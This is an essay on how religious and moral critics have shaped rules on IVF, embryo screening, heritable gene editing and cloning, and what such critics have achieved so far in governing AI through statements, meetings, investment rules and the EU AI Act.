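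The federal government then moved further from the critics. During the 2024 campaign Donald Trump promised that the government or insurers would pay for IVF. In February 2025 he signed an order asking officials for ways to make it cheaper, and in October he announced discounted fertility drugs and guidance making it easier for employers to offer fertility cover. The drugs went on sale through a government website in February 2026. Catholic bishops objected to the policy. It also fell well short of Trump's promise, because neither the government nor insurers had to pay for treatment.

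### Choosing between embryos

In 2008 the Vatican condemned testing embryos before transfer as the expression of a "eugenic mentality". Fertility clinics now routinely test embryos, mostly for single-gene diseases or an abnormal number of chromosomes.

A newer kind of embryo screening estimates each embryo's chances of developing conditions that many genes influence, such as diabetes or schizophrenia, by adding up thousands of small genetic effects. At least three American companies were selling it by the end of 2025. Orchid charged about $2,500 per embryo. Nucleus Genomics advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have your best baby". Herasight charged up to $50,000 and offered predictions of intelligence.

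The predictions are weak. In 2019 geneticists estimated that picking the embryo with the highest genetic score for IQ out of ten would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average, though Herasight says its newer methods do better. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised doctors in 2024 not to offer such screening. No federal law limits which traits American parents may select. British clinics may test only for conditions that the HFEA has approved, but some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data from their clinics and sent it to an American company.

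### Why the teaching lost, and where it held

As in the parliamentary votes on embryos, people who wanted the treatment could usually be seen and heard. Childless couples wrote to doctors in the 1940s, and patients filled the Alabama capitol in 2024. The critics spoke for embryos or future children, who could not speak for themselves.

Most people may see no harm in IVF because they don't think an embryo is a person, but many who do think so also approve of it. The Baptist Record cites Pew's 2024 survey, which asked people how well the statement "an embryo is a person with rights" described their view. Among those who answered extremely or very well, 59 per cent called access to IVF a good thing and 13 per cent called it a bad thing. Some of them may have had in mind IVF that destroys no embryos, which the Southern Baptists would also accept, but the figure is still hard to explain unless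 the couple counted for more than the embryo. Opinion is much less settled on destroying embryos. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that a quarter of adults would outlaw destroying embryos created in IVF, about a third opposed such a law, and four in ten had no view.

This explanation fits contraception less well, because contraception has no unseen victim. Paul VI argued from the nature of the act and its effects on marriage and society. The simpler explanation is that believers alone had to live with the unwanted pregnancies that came from obeying, and they saw little harm in disobeying.

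Catholic hospitals are the clearest exception. They treat about one in seven American hospital patients, and the bishops' directives forbid them to provide IVF, contraception or sterilisation for birth control. Their patients may want these services as much as anyone, but the Church does not have to persuade them because it controls the buildings and the staff contracts. *Donum Vitae* reminded Catholic hospital staff that their contracts often included these moral obligations. The refusal has little effect on access to IVF, which Americans mostly get from private clinics. It matters more to a woman who wants to be sterilised straight after giving birth and must instead have a second operation somewhere else.

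Critics also continued to influence public funding. In December 2025 congressional leaders dropped IVF coverage for military families from the annual defence bill, although both chambers had included it in their drafts.

The end of donor anonymity in Britain is the exception that best supports the explanation, though it took decades. In 1960 Halilidie Smith complained that the debate on donor insemination had paid too little attention to the child, who was permanently involved and had agreed to nothing. The archbishop's commission had also objected to the secrecy. Doctors and parents kept the secret anyway, while the children were too young to complain or did not know. Some of the children grew up, found out and went to court. Since April 2005 British clinics have had to use donors who agree that any resulting child may learn their identity at 18.

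## International declarations and the limits on heritable genetic change

Churches failed to persuade most of their own members about IVF, but the side they took on heritable genetic change has prevailed for more than forty years. A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, five of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed it.

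### Why the opposition has lasted

People objected to IVF mostly because they believed that an embryo has the moral standing of a person, or that conception should follow from sex between husband and wife. Opposition to heritable change doesn't depend on either belief. The Center for Genetics and Society, a secular American campaign group, objects in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* to the danger, the social effects and the risk of eugenics. Many scientists agree with the group. *Human germline gene modification*, a 1999 article in The Lancet, called for a prohibition because harm might not appear until the child had grown up, or until later generations.

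There is also little medical need for heritable editing. If both parents carry one faulty copy of the gene behind cystic fibrosis, on average one embryo in four will have the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. Testing isn't enough when every embryo would be affected, for instance because both parents have cystic fibrosis. Such couples are rare, though editing might also help people who produce very few embryos.

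The Catholic Church can't easily use this argument, because it condemns embryo testing too. Its 2008 instruction ruled out heritable change because the risks to the child were then too high and because the technique requires IVF. Better science would remove only the first reason, and clergy in other churches may not share the second. *Dutch Christian Faith Leaders Deliberating Human Germline Gene Editing* (Geuverink, Gitsels and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 Dutch church leaders, from conservative to liberal, nine of whom favoured editing to prevent disease. The researchers found them through their own contacts and 26 others did not take part, so the split can't be taken to represent Dutch clergy as a whole. The interviews do show that a religious leader can oppose embryo loss and still support editing to prevent disease.

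Safety has probably been the most important reason for limits on heritable genetic change. CRISPR, the editing tool that biologists introduced in 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair it. The repair can go wrong, or only some of the embryo's cells may carry the change, a problem called mosaicism. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that cutting a gene in human embryos often caused the loss of part or all of a chromosome.

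Finally, heritable editing has no patient group like the couples who filled the Alabama capitol. Mitochondrial donation has one, and Britain approved it in 2015 although it also changes what children inherit. The limit on heritable change has therefore held best where few patients were asking for it to be lifted. It doesn't rest on public disgust, since 72 per cent of Americans told Pew in 2018 that changing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth would be appropriate, though only 19 per cent said the same about making a baby more intelligent.

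Most scientists have opposed heritable editing only for the time being. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the organisers of an international summit in 2015 wanted no clinical use until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was a consensus in favour. In 2017 the US National Academies suggested that doctors might one day use heritable editing against certain serious diseases, and did not ask for a ban or moratorium. The religious leaders who signed the 1983 resolution wanted a permanent ban, so they would lose many of their allies if the technique became safe.

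### The main rules and whom they bind

| Rule | Is it binding? | On whom |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the US gene therapy committee, 1985–2019 | Only as a condition of funding | Researchers with NIH money |
| Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, 1997 | Yes, as a treaty | The countries that ratify it, 29 by 2022 |
| UNESCO's genome declaration, 1997 | No | Nobody in law; member states made a moral commitment |
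| US budget rider, since December 2015 | Yes, one budget at a time | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and so anyone who needs its permission for a trial |

Alexander Capron, James Childress and the microbiologist Susan Gottesman wrote the American committee's refusal over lunch on 1 April 1985. Their text, with small changes, committed the RAC not to "entertain proposals for germ-line alterations" at present. It covered only deliberate attempts, so a gene therapy that accidentally changed a patient's eggs or sperm did not break it. Walters and colleagues traced the wording through every revision and found that the commitment stayed the same until 2019. In April 2015, after Chinese scientists had edited human embryos in the laboratory, the NIH director, Francis Collins, quoted the commitment as one of his reasons for refusing to fund such work. Four years later the NIH abolished the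 committee, which left the commitment without effect.

Politicians started the European process. In 1981 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, held a public hearing on genetic engineering in Copenhagen. The next year it declared that human dignity implies a right to inherit "a genetic pattern which has not been artificially changed" (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, 1982). In 1990, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, Europe's justice ministers backed a proposal by the Council's secretary general, Catherine Lalumière, for a convention on medicine and human rights. The Assembly took up the idea in 1991 after a report by Marcelo Palacios, a Spanish doctor and socialist politician. Governments began signing the convention in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997.

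Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention allows doctors and researchers to modify a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to introduce "any modification in the genome of any descendants". Germany has never signed, partly because many Germans thought the convention did too little to protect embryos and vulnerable patients. Britain stayed out because it thought the rules were too strict, which left it free to approve mitochondrial donation. Both countries' own laws prohibit heritable editing.

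After CRISPR arrived, a Council of Europe committee re-examined Article 13 and decided that the conditions for changing it "were not met" (*Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13*, 2022). It clarified that scientists may edit embryos in research with the proper body's approval, but may never use those embryos for procreation. It also tied "disease" to accepted medical standards, which rules out the argument that shortness or average intelligence is a condition to treat.

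UNESCO's declaration has far wider support and much less force. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, chaired by the French judge Noëlle Lenoir, prepared it, and according to UNESCO the member states adopted it unanimously and by acclamation on 11 November 1997. The *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls the genome, in a symbolic sense, the heritage of humanity, and rejects reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. It names heritable change only as a practice that might be contrary to dignity and leaves the bioethics committee to advise on it, so governments that disagreed about heritable change could all vote for the declaration. In 2015 the committee recommended a moratorium on heritable change.

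The American rider is the most effective of these rules because it blocks a permission that every trial needs. Anyone who wants to test a new biological treatment on people must apply to the FDA and may begin if the agency doesn't object within 30 days. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The 30 days therefore never start, and nobody can lawfully run the trial, whoever is paying. The Dickey-Wicker amendment, by contrast, has never stopped private laboratories.

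Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, led the effort to pass the rider. The House committee also wanted the FDA to consult experts from faith-based institutions. In 2019 a Democratic-controlled subcommittee dropped the rider, and the full committee put it back within weeks.

The rider also stops American doctors from offering mitochondrial donation, which Walters and colleagues describe as a spillover from a rule aimed at edited embryos. Within a year, one family had avoided the rule by having part of a similar procedure done in Mexico. Their doctor, John Zhang, a fertility specialist from New York, announced the birth of a boy in 2016.

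### The cloning treaty that nobody got

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning people. Every member state opposed reproductive cloning, and Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that they had all agreed on the terms of a treaty.

The Holy See, which attends the UN as an observer without a vote, wanted a ban on research cloning as well as reproductive cloning, as did the United States, Costa Rica and several dozen other countries. In research cloning, scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb. The Holy See believed that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would allow people to make cloned embryos as long as they destroyed them. Belgium led a rival group that wanted to ban reproductive cloning at once and leave research cloning to each country.

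On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The General Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer to agreement. In late 2004 Italy suggested a declaration instead of a treaty, and the General Assembly adopted one on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning*, 2005).

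In the 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, member states called on one another to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity. A government that considers research cloning compatible with human dignity can read this as no restriction at all. Britain voted against the declaration and said it would not affect research already under way. Islamic countries had abstained in the committee vote that February, and opponents told Times Higher Education that such a divided vote carried little authority (*UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents*, 2005). The declaration also called for a ban on genetic engineering that may be contrary to human dignity, which is equally open to interpretation.

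*UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*, by the Catholic lobbying group C-Fam, called the result a "historic pro-life victory". Legally it was a defeat, because the world still has no global treaty against cloning babies, even though every government said it opposed cloning them. The Holy See's position was consistent, because someone who thinks that destroying an embryo is killing has reason to refuse a treaty that seems to tolerate it. But the British regulator was already licensing research cloning in 2005, and the narrower treaty would not have made that easier. The supporters of a total ban gave up a binding rule and got no protection for embryos. The practical harm so far has been small, because nobody is known to have cloned a baby and many countries have their own bans.

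### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child the next year. The editing was unnecessary because clinics can wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the mother or child. It also did not work as planned, since neither twin received the natural variant known to protect people, and one kept a working copy of the gene.

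Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade doctors to alter the genes of embryos intended for reproduction, but the rules carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui presented an ethics approval for his embryo-editing project from a private hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital denied that its committee had met to discuss the project, and provincial investigators concluded that the approval was forged. Clinics were not supposed to give fertility treatment to people with HIV, so his team had other men take the fathers' blood tests.

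The trial came to light through a reporter rather than through anyone responsible for overseeing He. Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found it in a public Chinese register and published the story on 25 November 2018, on the eve of a second international summit, held in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known or suspected what He was planning, and some had advised against it, but none had warned the public. William Hurlbut, a Stanford ethicist who had sat on President Bush's bioethics council, had spent hours discussing moral questions with He but had not dissuaded him.

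China had no law aimed at gene-edited babies, so prosecutors charged He with "illegal medical practices". In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and he served the sentence (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China's new civil code then required gene and embryo research to respect ethics and the public interest, and since March 2021 implanting an edited or cloned embryo has been a crime, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines against any clinical research on heritable editing.

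Two decades of declarations and ethics rules did not stop He Jiankui, but because of them hardly anyone defended him afterwards. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe repeated its earlier view that editing the human germ line would cross a line "viewed as ethically inviolable". In 2021 a World Health Organization committee made a more practical proposal, a way for people to report illegal or unsafe editing. This might have helped the scientists who knew about He's work and were unsure whom to tell.

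### Companies, moratorium calls and the law in late 2026

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about Manhattan Project, a new American company that hoped to create gene-edited babies free of genetic disease. It was the first company to announce such a plan publicly, and Tie wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company, renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 over what Tie called a conflict between its founders (Undark, 2026). Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio of California, had stopped work in late 2025. No regulator had shut down either company. A Wired report, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, attributed both closures to money and internal conflict.

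Two companies have continued to work on heritable editing. Preventive, whose reported investors include Sam Altman of OpenAI, describes its work as laboratory research on safety. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that editing an adult who is already ill usually can't reverse the damage (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, was testing its methods on cells in New York when Stein visited in September (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

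In June 2026 American researchers reported editing human embryos, none of them meant for pregnancy, with base editing, a more precise technique that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands (Dattaro 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*). The work came from Egli's laboratory, which had earlier found the chromosome loss. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called the research exciting and asked for a temporary moratorium on heritable use.

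Scientists and companies have made most of the recent calls for a halt. In 2019 a group including Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years. In May 2025 two scientific societies and an industry body, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, asked for ten years (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). They repeated the call that November, after reports about the start-ups, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt 2026) based the case for a halt on lack of medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethics. These groups also have a commercial reason to object. Their members develop treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, and a baby harmed by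 embryo editing could turn the public against all gene therapy. The 1985 refusal reflected the same worry.

Churches have supported the calls, sometimes in careless wording. In 2022 the World Council of Churches, which represents more than 580 million Christians, backed "a worldwide moratorium on applying CRISPR gene editing technology to the human genome". Taken literally, that would cover treatments for sick people, such as the first CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease, which regulators in Britain and the United States approved the following year. The 1983 resolution had caused the same confusion.

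No moratorium has legal force, so the limits depend on national law. In the United States, they depend on Congress renewing the rider, and some observers told NPR in 2025 that the Trump administration's enthusiasm for IVF and deregulation might change the rules. If Congress dropped the rider, the FDA would review applications in confidence, with no public committee like the RAC. Walters and colleagues want to replace the RAC with two bodies, a technical panel at the FDA and a bioethics commission that would consult religious and civic groups. The commission's recommendations would require a response, as in the 1970s.

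Tie has suggested using the "Right to Try" laws that several states have passed as another way around the rider (Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*). Most of these laws let seriously ill patients take drugs that have already passed a first trial in people. An embryo does not easily fit the description of a seriously ill patient, and the rider prevents the first trial.

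Preventive would find it simpler to leave the country, and Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that it has looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. The Oviedo Convention does not bind the Emirates, and neither UNESCO's declaration nor the UN's gives anyone the power to stop a clinic there. In October 2026 two bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, asked for common standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026), but no government has yet proposed a treaty to provide that oversight.

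## What moral critics of AI have done so far

Moral critics of AI face a technology that companies already sell, whereas critics of heritable gene editing have mostly opposed something that hardly anyone was doing. AI companies are often glad to meet their critics, who have published a great deal and held many meetings, but few new rules have followed.

The table sorts the main items into statements, meetings, and documented changes to laws, company policies or investor rules. Outsiders can check the changes more easily than the statements or meetings, though the changes may have had causes other than the critics.

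| Date | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Google closes an outside ethics council nine days after announcing it | Change in company policy, by reversal |
| February 2020 | The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics | Statement |
| January 2025 | Two Vatican departments publish *Antiqua et Nova* | Statement |
| February 2025 | EU bans on "social scoring" and some other uses of AI take effect | Change in law, with many causes |
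| October 2025 | Religious leaders join scientists and politicians in asking for a ban on superintelligence | Statement |
| May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV releases *Magnifica Humanitas*, with an Anthropic co-founder among the speakers | Statement and meeting |
| June 2026 | North American Jesuits write to Congress | Statement |
| September 2026 | The US Catholic bishops' new AI task force becomes public | Meetings |
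| 30 October 2026 | The Pope addresses AI scientists at the Vatican | Meeting and statement |
| 18 November 2026 | The US bishops add AI to their investment guidelines | Change in investment rules |

### The Rome Call and its signers

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, signed a short document called the Rome Call with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food and agriculture agency and an Italian government minister. The signers promised to work towards AI that people can understand, that leaves nobody out and that does not create bias. They also said that someone must always answer for what a system does, and that systems should be reliable, secure and respectful of privacy. The document does not require signers to report on what they have done, and nobody checks whether they keep their promises.

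Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023. The network company Cisco and the Archbishop of Canterbury signed in April 2024, and leaders of several Asian religions signed at a ceremony in Hiroshima that July. Google, Meta and OpenAI were not among the first signers in 2020, when Anthropic did not yet exist.

Facial recognition is a good test of whether the Rome Call changed what companies did, because the text names it as a technology in need of new regulation. In June 2020 IBM, a signatory, announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Microsoft, which had also signed, said it would not sell its version to American police until a national law governed it. That same week Amazon, which had not signed, barred police from using its software for a year. All three companies acted within weeks of the murder of George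 Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, during protests across American cities. The protests can explain all three decisions, whereas the Rome Call can explain at most IBM's and Microsoft's.

The document has had a clearer use inside the Church. Catholic Charities USA's *AI Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities 2026* (2026) lists it among the sources that welfare agencies should consult, along with their diocese's AI policy. Vatican City also has its own AI guidelines, but fewer than a thousand people live there.

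### From *Antiqua et Nova* to the encyclical

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note from the Vatican's doctrine and culture departments, distinguishes human from artificial intelligence. Engineers call a system intelligent if it performs a task well, but the note describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, who has a body and relationships and can seek what is true and good. It concludes that AI is something people make, and that people remain responsible for what it does. The note also condemns passing off an AI as a human being, especially to deceive.

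A reader can reject the philosophy and still accept the practical conclusion. Software can refuse someone a loan or choose a target without understanding anything, so it matters who is responsible for what it does. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops built its own positions on the note, according to the conference's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The Vatican came closest to rule-making through Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI. He joined the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI in 2023 and became chair of an Italian government commission on AI and the news media in January 2024. The UN body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, and the General Assembly created both in August 2025. His role resembles the institutional access that Grzymala-Busse describes, but he was one of about forty members of the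 UN body and sat as an expert, not as a delegate of the Holy See.

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers and employers in the industrial age. He asks states for strong legal frameworks and independent oversight, because it is "not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract". He says it is "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI, and wants to be able to trace who ordered any strike that uses it. Companies should not systematically sacrifice jobs for profit, and both developers and politicians should slow down and reflect, according to Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*

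Leo writes that a "more moral AI is not enough" if a few people decide what that morality is. This applies directly to companies that try to give their models good values. A company could follow all the encyclical's other recommendations about its products and still fail this one, because it concerns who holds the power.

Some of the requests are concrete, such as age limits on online platforms, but many leave governments to work out how to meet them. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Leo told the launch audience the Church did not "possess technical answers". This modesty protects his standing, since nobody can fault him on a technical detail, but it also leaves someone else to draft the rules.

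The Trump administration did not take up the request for binding law. In June, eight days after the encyclical's release, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to cooperate voluntarily with national security agencies. The order took the voluntary approach that the Pope had called insufficient, though it was not a reply to him. According to America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, it was mainly about cybersecurity, and the administration had no legislative programme for regulating AI. The previous December, Trump had tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules.

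### The October meeting

On 30 October Leo spoke to AI researchers at a Vatican meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), the meeting let the Vatican's AI commission question AI experts.

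The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attended the private session beforehand and describes it in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). The speakers were Max Tegmark, who leads the institute; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and Valérie Pisano, who heads a Canadian AI research centre. Marcus agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is "untenable", and with many of Tegmark's suggestions for what the commission might propose. None of the four works for a frontier company. The commission heard strong criticism of the industry, though perhaps not much in its defence.

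In an address the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo said that people still choose what AI becomes and may reject some uses of it. He said that machines are tools, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He also said that decisions about life, freedom and force must stay under informed human control, and that the benefits of AI should reach those most in need. In his view, many of the ethical principles are already known, but the world lacks institutions able to apply them.

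Leo also said that a reliable system serving people is worth more than an extremely powerful one whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control. This comes close to an argument against the race to build frontier AI, though he did not ask anyone to stop.

Leo's complaint about institutions closely resembles the one American religious leaders made in their 1980 letter, but those leaders had a commission to turn to. When Leo asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm, no international body with authority over AI companies existed to receive his request.

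### Letters to Congress and the bishops' task force

The Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States tried to put the encyclical into a form that legislators could use. Its letter of 2 June 2026 to congressional leaders has sections on economic inequality, defence, children and workers' rights. Chris Kellerman, the Jesuit who wrote it, told America Magazine that he wanted to save members of Congress from reading the whole encyclical. He thought the Church could fail by giving orders on technical matters it does not understand or by offering principles too vague to use.

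Kellerman saw a "real hunger" for moral guidance among lawmakers, who otherwise hear mostly from AI companies. He wrote the letter, so he is not a neutral witness, but he had a sensible reason for optimism because AI did not yet divide Congress by party, and he could find supporters of child protection and help for workers on both sides. He planned to meet with members and their staff, and wanted Jesuit institutions around the country to contact their own representatives. Churches did best in the embryo debates when they had allies in several parties, so seeking support from both parties looks like a better plan than relying on one.

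In the *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (USCCB, 2025), several committee chairmen of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops asked Congress for a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles. The conference's new task force on AI became public in September 2026, when *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reported that bishops were meeting technology leaders and legislators. The task force's chairman is Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley.

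Cantú told the other bishops in November that the task force would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI". It will also track AI's effects on jobs and collect good practice for schools and parents. Cantú has acknowledged that bishops "don't know much" about technology but said they are learning quickly. Three academics advise the task force, including the bioethicist Charles Camosy, whose main concern is keeping human beings at the centre of health care, according to Newsday's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026).

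The effect of the meetings is hard to judge. Executives may be persuaded or may only gain publicity, and no company appears to have announced a new policy because of them. The bishops have more control over Catholic hospitals, where they could set rules on AI, as they do on IVF, without having to persuade any company.

### Catholic money

In November the US bishops approved investment guidelines that contain the clearest rule an American church has made on AI. Their conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". It will also encourage companies to protect children from online exploitation and support workers who lose their jobs to automation. The bishops apply the guidelines to their own money and share them with dioceses, religious communities and other Catholic organisations (Christian 2026, *US bishops revamp their investment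 guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto*).

The rule binds the conference, but its meaning is uncertain. The bishops' 2003 guidelines excluded embryonic stem cell research and human cloning, and a fund manager can find out whether a company does either. Deciding whether an AI product fails to safeguard human dignity takes much more judgement. Two careful Catholic managers could disagree about a company whose chatbot has harmed a teenager, or one that sells computing power to an army.

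Refusing to invest also puts little pressure on a large company, because other people will buy the shares. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies preparing to sell shares to the public. Once such a company is listed, every Catholic fund that follows the guidelines has to decide whether the company meets them.

Shareholders who stay can ask questions and propose resolutions. After the encyclical, CBIS (2026), a Catholic investment firm, advised investors to ask companies how they govern their AI systems. The Sisters of St Joseph of Brentwood, an order of Catholic nuns in New York, had already gone further. In 2019 they led a shareholder proposal that Amazon stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the software did not endanger people's rights. It won about 2 per cent of the vote. A second proposal, for an independent study of the risks,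 won about 27 per cent.

Both proposals failed, but the nuns had put the problem to Amazon's shareholders the year before protests forced the company to restrict police use. The two results also fit what happened in the early 1980s, when a request for an inquiry into genetic engineering did far better than a call for a ban.

### Other religious bodies and the call to ban superintelligence

Evangelicals began early, with a statement of principles on AI that the Southern Baptists' public policy office published in April 2019. In June 2023 the denomination's annual meeting passed a resolution calling for great care in developing and regulating AI, and the World Council of Churches issued a statement on unregulated AI the same month. In 2019 the law committee of American Conservative Judaism approved a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins that people remain responsible under Jewish law for what their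 machines do. In 2024 Saudi Arabia's AI authority and an organisation of Islamic countries launched a charter on AI for the Muslim world.

These texts agree that AI should serve people and that people must answer for it. Both principles are easy to agree on, because no company openly opposes them.

In May 2025 two evangelical leaders well disposed towards President Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, made a more specific request. They wrote to Trump in favour of AI that cures diseases and against smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control, and suggested an advisory body to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. A similar request had worked in 1980, but by 2025 there was no longer a standing commission to take it up.

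Moore and Benanti both signed a statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute published that October. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

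The list of signers resembles that of the 1983 resolution on genetic engineering, which drew from the religious right and left. The new request is better designed because it sets conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence, so people who want the technology eventually can sign alongside people who never want it. The conditions are loose, since the statement does not say who would decide that scientists agree or how much public support is enough. No government has adopted the ban.

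### Ethics councils and the European law

National ethics councils have mostly examined AI one use at a time, as they did medicine. Germany's council published a report, *Humans and Machines*, in March 2023 at the request of the president of the Bundestag. It covered AI in medicine, schools, public communication and administration, and concluded that AI should extend human abilities and never replace human judgement and responsibility. France ran a trial committee on digital ethics from 2019 and made it permanent in 2024. Neither body can make a government act on its advice.

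The EU has gone furthest towards writing moral limits on AI into law, but its first attempt went badly for the moral critics. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to draft ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the few ethicists in the group, helped to draft its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In a 2019 newspaper article he wrote that industry members had insisted on removing the phrase, so the guidelines listed only "critical concerns". He called the result "ethics washing", or ethical talk that makes regulation look unnecessary.

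Some of those limits became law anyway. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. It also prohibits some kinds of manipulation and most uses of emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Commission's first draft in 2021 already banned social scoring, and digital rights groups and members of the European Parliament then pressed for more prohibitions.

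Industry had kept red lines out of the advisory document from Metzinger's group, but it could not keep them out of the Act once elected politicians were writing it. Metzinger was far from the only cause of the resulting bans. The Act does not cover military AI, so it does not include another of his red lines, on lethal autonomous weapons.

### Company councils and the charge of cover

Google announced an outside ethics council on 26 March 2019. The council was to meet four times that year. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest against James over her views on transgender people and immigration. One member withdrew, and on 4 April Google closed the council.

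The quarrel was about one appointment, but the council was poorly designed from the start. Google alone had chosen the council's members, subject and timetable, so objectors had nobody else to complain to. Google could also end the council without giving a formal reason. A president can do much the same with a bioethics commission, though a commission at least has a public charter and open meetings.

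Companies have since preferred to consult moral critics less formally. Church leaders and executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn have met for about a decade in a series called the Minerva Dialogues. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should think and behave. It thanked outside readers including Brendan McGuire, a Catholic parish priest in Silicon Valley, and Bishop Paul Tighe of the Vatican's culture department. It is unclear whether either man's comments changed the text, and finding out would require comparing the drafts.

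The most disputed contact came at the launch of the encyclical, where Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke on the same platform as the Pope. He said that ambition, competition and financial pressure affect AI developers, so they need "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He also said there was "a real possibility" that AI will displace human labour on a very large scale.

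Critics called his presence a papal stamp of approval, according to Winfield and colleagues. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Trump administration, which had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology after it refused to give the military unrestricted use. Some people could therefore also see the invitation as taking a side in an American political dispute, as well as advertising a product.

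Brian Boyd, who works on relations with religious groups at the Future of Life Institute, replied that the invitation was like a papal audience with a head of state, which recognises importance without endorsing anything. His view carries some weight because his institute campaigns for limits on the whole industry. But he was not a detached observer, since he also praised Anthropic's "genuine goodwill" and the institute later organised the October meeting with the Vatican.

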